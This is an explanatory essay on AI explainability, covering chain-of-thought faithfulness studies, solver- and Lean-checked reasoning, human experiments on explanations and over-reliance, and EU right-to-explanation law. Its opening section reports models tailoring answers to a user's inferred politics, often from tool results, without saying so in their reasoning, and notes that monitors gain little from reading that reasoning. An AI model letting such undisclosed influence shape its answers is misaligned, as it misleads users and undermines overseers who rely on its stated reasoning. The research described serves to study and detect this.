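AI agents, models that use tools such as search and email, take in a lot of text that no user typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a cue affects what appears in a model's stated reasoning. They gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences before asking for a response. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the evidence suggested that the user was either liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

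Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the preference and counted how often the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also happened less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when it was given directly in a summary.

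A low rate is only a serious problem if many answers follow the cue in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

unreported influence = share of answers that follow the cue × share of those whose reasoning doesn't say so

If half of all answers follow the cue and this is stated in the reasoning for 60% of them, the rate of undisclosed influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. For every model, this rate was higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The exact rates depend on the judge, as in Young's study, but the main findings held with a second judge.

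Instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in unreported influence between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unreported influence from user messages increased.

They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to look for signs of tailoring. Given a response that followed the user's preference and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the final answer improved this by one to two points for cues in the user's message and by no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitoring model gained two to three points in both cases. So a monitor could learn little about this kind of influence from the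 reasoning that it couldn't already infer from the answer.

### Incomplete reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Told that a professor favours C, a model might look for arguments for C and base its answer on them. Reasoning that lists those arguments but leaves out the professor would be accurate but incomplete.

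To test this, they took cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint and replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and about 60% in one. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though the hint test had classed it as unfaithful.

Their other main experiment is less convincing. They generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For a small Gemma model with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% over 16 responses, which they take as a sign that a single response is often merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 90%, and a user normally reads one response. Extra responses made little difference for hints in metadata or hints that marked an option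 with black squares.

The distinction between false and incomplete reasons still seems right, so a rate of 25% on the hint test doesn't mean the other 75% of explanations are false. Whether an incomplete explanation is acceptable depends on the reader. A student who wants to follow an argument may not care that a professor's name prompted it, but an auditor looking for discrimination cares mainly about the influences an explanation leaves out.

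### Using stated reasons to predict answers

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because a strong model is less likely to fall for a crude hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do in similar cases. For example, they ask a model whether a patient has heart disease and have it explain its answer. Another model, the predictor, then sees a second patient who differs in one or two details, and guesses what the first model will answer. It makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. The score is

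(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the score is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Explanations that made every prediction right would score 100%.

The 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing the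 principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

A high score doesn't show that an explanation describes how a model works, just as high fidelity doesn't show that extracted rules do. An explanation with a high score is still useful to people who have to anticipate the model's decisions.

A model can also propose a change to the input that would reverse its own answer. Anyone can check this by making the change and running the model again, which could appeal to a rejected loan applicant. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the proposed change worked more often for larger models, with an increase of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and that the edited text stayed close in meaning to the original. Young found no such relationship between size and mentioning hints, and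 Mayne and colleagues found one only in some families of models, so the benefit of size seems to depend on what a test measures. A successful change shows only that this change is enough to reverse the decision, and other changes might work equally well.

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something harmful. This can work even when the reasoning is incomplete, as long as signs of such plans usually appear in the text. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disclosed in 2026 that the reasoning of some of their newest models had become harder to monitor.

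### Letting a solver derive the answer

Another approach is to build a system whose answer has to come from its stated derivation. *Logic-LM* (2023) does this in three stages. A language model translates a question into a symbolic language, a solver derives the result by fixed rules, and a last step turns the result back into English. LINC also translates the question into logic, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both systems among the early attempts. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Lyu and colleagues, translates questions into programs, for example in Python, and runs them. In these systems the language model takes both the rules and the facts from the text, whereas in DeepProbLog a person writes the rules and a network supplies the facts.

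A puzzle has three sentences and the question "Can Dana open the pharmacy?" The table shows a correct translation and one with a common mistake.

| Sentence | Correct translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Every night nurse has a key. | if nurse(x) then key(x) | if nurse(x) then key(x) |
| Only people with a key can open the pharmacy. | if opens(x) then key(x) | if key(x) then opens(x) |
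| Dana is a night nurse. | nurse(Dana) | nurse(Dana) |

With the correct translation, the solver derives that Dana has a key. It can't derive that she can open the pharmacy, because the door might also need a code, and it can't derive that she can't open it. The right answer is therefore that the sentences don't settle the question. With the faulty translation, the solver also derives "Dana can open the pharmacy" from "Dana has a key", so it answers yes.

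Every step of the second derivation is valid. A solver rejects formulas that break the rules of its language, such as one with a missing bracket, but the faulty formula is well formed. The solver also receives only the formulas, so it cannot compare them with the English sentences. *Logic-LM* therefore guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the derivation still shows how the system reached "yes", but for a different puzzle.

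Someone who knows the puzzle can find the mistake by reading three short lines, which is much easier than searching a model's weights. Longer problems give the model more chances to mistranslate. If it translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three sentences right 86% of the time, but would get all ten sentences of a longer problem right only 60% of the time.

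The solver's derivation also doesn't show why the model chose a particular translation. If the prompt added that a professor thinks Dana can open the pharmacy, this hint might lead the model to write the faulty formula, and the derivation would not mention the professor. Researchers could run the planted-hint test on the translation step to find out how often this happens. A language model can also introduce errors at the last stage if it writes the final answer. *Logic-LM* allows a fixed rule to write the answer instead, which avoids this problem.

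Some methods produce text that resembles a solver's derivation without using a solver. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) trains a model to imitate a solver's steps, and *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) has a model write its reasoning in symbolic notation. This may make the reasoning more accurate, and a separate program could check such steps more easily than ordinary prose. Unless they are checked, the steps are as uncertain as any other text from a language model.

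### Do stronger models still need a solver?

Early solver systems brought large gains on some tests. Olausson, Gu and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was about 26 percentage points more accurate with LINC than with written reasoning on ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles in simple, artificial English. On FOLIO, which uses more natural sentences, the two methods did about equally well. The difference may be because simple sentences are easier to translate.

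He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver helps only when a problem has many possible solutions to search through and little of the reasoning is left implicit. One example is the zebra puzzle, in which the reader uses clues to work out who lives in which house and other details about them. With five houses and five properties, there are about 25 billion arrangements. A solver can rule most of them out systematically, whereas a model working in text has to keep track of every dead end. Given an example of the right format, even the small model CodeLlama-13B with a solver beat GPT-4o on difficult zebra puzzles. On deductions that needed only a few steps, GPT-4o did better by reasoning in text.

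GPT-4o dates from 2024, and language models have become much better at long chains of reasoning since then, so the solver may improve accuracy less now, at least on puzzles of this size. It would still improve the explanation, because its derivation describes how it reached its result. Even if a newer model solves every zebra puzzle in its own text, that text may not describe how the model did so.

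This advantage is limited to questions that someone can translate into symbolic form. Young notes that Faithful Chain-of-Thought doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where no symbolic version is feasible. A lender's rule that income must be at least 30,000 is easy to write in logic, but a rule requiring "stable employment" still needs a judgement about what counts as stable. If the language model makes that judgement, the solver can't explain it.

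### What a proof checker certifies

People can state many mathematical questions precisely enough for a computer to check the answers. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models write mathematical proofs, and a small core program verifies that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. *Logic-LM*'s solver has to find a derivation itself, whereas Lean can check one that a language model proposes. A mathematician then doesn't have to trust the model or its written reasoning, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

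For the same reason, a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and Lean accepts one, the accepted proof contains no record of the other 999. A proof about a network can also leave out how the network works. Checking four cases proves that the small XOR network outputs 1 if and only if exactly one of its two on/off inputs is on. The same proof works for the counting network and the comparing network, so it gives a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show which calculation the network performs.

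Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Its natural numbers start at 0, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about differences that is false under ordinary subtraction. Given the faulty translation of the pharmacy puzzle, Lean would certify that Dana can open the door. Users can also add assumptions without proving them, so a reviewer has to check which ones a proof relies on.

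A reviewer who trusts Lean needs to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any added assumptions. This takes far less work than checking the whole proof, since a theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. With a chain of thought, the reviewer has to check every sentence, because any of them could be wrong or irrelevant.

The difference matters for the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them, and many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without a formal version could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those arguments themselves. For the formalised results, they have to confirm that each Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

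Few decisions about people can be proved correct, but a formal check can still cover part of a decision. Yang gives the example of an AI agent that handles refund requests. A rule can compare the proposed amount with the company's policy before any money is sent, whatever reasons the agent has written. The rule can block a $500 refund on a $50 purchase, but an engineer would still have to investigate the model to learn why the agent proposed $500.

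## Do explanations help the people who depend on them?

Where no formal check is available, a loan officer, doctor or judge often decides whether to follow a model's advice, perhaps with the help of an explanation. The explanation could help them predict what the model will do, make better decisions, or trust the model only when it is right, which researchers call appropriate reliance. It can do one of these without the others. Even a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computed, guarantees none of them, so researchers have to test whether explanations help by running experiments with people.

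### Showing people the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested models simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices using a linear formula. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. One version used two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms), and another used eight. The versions gave almost exactly the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

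In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no formula. So a formula can help people predict a model, but only if the formula is short.

Seeing the two-fact formula didn't help people make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-fact formula departed from the predictions about as much as those who had the eight-fact model without its formula, even though in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

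The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised the predicted price by $700,000. The most surprising result was that, in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who didn't, even though they could have spotted the problem in it.

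Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those with the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the formula made no significant difference.

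Such a warning requires someone to know which cases are unusual. The researchers knew because they had read the formula and noticed how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped people who had time to study the model for weaknesses, but not people pricing one apartment after another.

### When the advice is wrong

If a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that this could explain many earlier successes of explanations. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI system that explained its answers. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the decisions would have been most accurate without the people.

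Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or an expert had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short argument from an expert.

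On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights from LIME reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve on confidence scores in the other two tasks either, even when an expert supplied them.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In an invented example, an AI is right 84% of the time, and explanations make people accept 2 more of every 100 right answers and 10 more of every 100 wrong ones. People's accuracy rises by 1.7 percentage points from the first effect and falls by 1.6 from the second, so it hardly changes overall.

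The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

### How a convincing explanation misleads

An explanation usually presents the case for one answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a classifier might call it positive and highlight the opening. Bansal and colleagues point out that a participant could easily stop reading there and miss the ending. Even if the highlight is faithful, meaning that those words did lead the classifier to its answer, it would draw attention away from the evidence that the answer is wrong.

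Fluent text creates a similar risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (2026), Matschak, Ilja and colleagues gave 200 people AI support for a price classification task and showed some of them which features had influenced each answer. The explanations directly reduced harmful use of the advice, but they also increased trust in the AI's competence and shifted perceived responsibility towards it, which encouraged people to rely on it too much.

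People who already trust a system may use its explanations most. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims using an AI's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanation more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence more tended to trust the AI less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations don't establish cause, but this comment suggests that distrust led to checking rather than the other way round.

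Explanations can raise the share of right decisions without making people better at spotting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. It found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong, but also no measurable drop in how often people corrected wrong advice. A gain of this size can come from following the AI more often. For example, if an AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, they gain 4 points where it is right and lose 1 where it is wrong, for a net gain of 3.

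### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

An obvious remedy for a one-sided explanation is to present the case for more than one answer. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both "positive" and "negative" reduced over-reliance on the AI's mistakes but was less useful when the AI was right. They then tried an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low (below about 89% for the reviews).

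This partly worked. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who rejects an answer on a four-option logic question still has to find the right one. The AI also made some mistakes with high confidence, and in those cases the adaptive version gave no counter-argument.

Telling people afterwards whether they were right may help them learn when to trust an AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by re-analysing the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The earlier analysis had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

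Berger and colleagues measured the gap between the team and its better member in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. When people had explanations but no feedback, teams did 0.31 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.48. When people had both, teams did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after every question and outperformed the AI, but explanations didn't increase their advantage. Feedback is also harder to provide outside an experiment. A lender often waits years to learn whether an approved applicant repays the loan, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid it.

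### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) measures more directly what explanations add. This meta-analysis covers 33 studies in which people had to choose an answer. It compares AI advice that includes explanations to both no advice and AI advice without explanations. Differences are again in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in performance | 95% interval |
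|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice rather than the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would mean one more right answer in about 220 reviews. Even that may be too optimistic, because studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with doubts about how people were assigned to groups, reported an average effect of 0.28. Without these studies, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

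Explanations can help in some tasks even if the average benefit is small. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people who inspected product images for defects did better with explainable AI than with a black box, and they were no slower (about 4.5 seconds per image compared with 4.6). This may be because an inspector can quickly check a suspected defect by looking at the product. A loan officer can't check in the same way whether an applicant's income justifies a score of −0.3.

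### Are rules or concepts better than heat maps?

Supporters of symbolic methods expect people to understand rules better than scores or highlighted pixels. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Although Stan and colleagues write that symbolic explanations align more closely with human reasoning, their review found few experiments with people. They recommend user studies or tests designed for auditors wherever the stakes are high.

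General research on explanations doesn't fill this gap. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* notes that most experiments on AI-supported decisions have tested feature-based explanations, such as attribution scores. Haag compared three formats with AI advice alone:

| Format | Effect on performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores or heat maps | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
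| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Changes that would or wouldn't alter the answer | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the formats were not statistically significant. The last row includes "anchors", which state conditions under which a prediction stays the same and so resemble rules. Haag grouped them with explanations of what would change the answer, so the table can't show whether rules work better than heat maps. The table also has no separate category for named concepts.

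Haag suggests that the best format for an explanation depends on the task. In one medical image task that he cites, people performed better and reported less mental effort when the explanation showed why the model gave an answer than when it described how the model worked in general. Other research suggests that showing hypothetical changes is more useful for exploring or learning about a system than for quick classification.

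Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' two-fact formula is at least as easy to read as most lists of rules. People could predict its output well but still didn't correct its mistakes, so a readable list of rules might have the same problem. Concept bottlenecks let users correct a wrong concept, but Koh and colleagues only simulated those corrections, so they didn't test whether people would notice the errors.

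### What a rejected applicant can demand

All these experiments tested people who make decisions with a model's help. A rejected loan applicant did not make the decision but may want to challenge it. European law gives such people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025.

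A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet judged them not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

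Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the required information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

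Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income, subtracts eight for each missed payment, and requires 20 points. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments gets 14 points and is rejected. The lender could explain that the application would have succeeded with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of €36,000. Either statement gives the applicant something they can check or dispute without understanding the formula.

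A lender that uses a neural network can find such statements by rerunning it with the applicant's details changed. A list of the network's weights would clearly fail the court's test, and the phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible reason that a language model made up afterwards. Rules extracted from the network would be risky for the same reason, unless the lender had checked that they held for this applicant. Attribution scores alone may not be enough, since a score for income doesn't show what income would have led to approval.

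Haag found that hypothetical changes didn't improve accuracy, but his participants were trying to classify cases correctly. An applicant wants to know what would have led to a different decision, so this use of hypothetical changes doesn't conflict with his finding. But a correct answer doesn't show that the lender's rule is fair or sensible.

The GDPR right covers decisions that are essentially automatic. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including many credit-scoring systems. Those affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December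 2027 for some, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act from those duties but applies only to high-risk systems, so it is debatable whether the postponement affects it. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a credit applicant's request.
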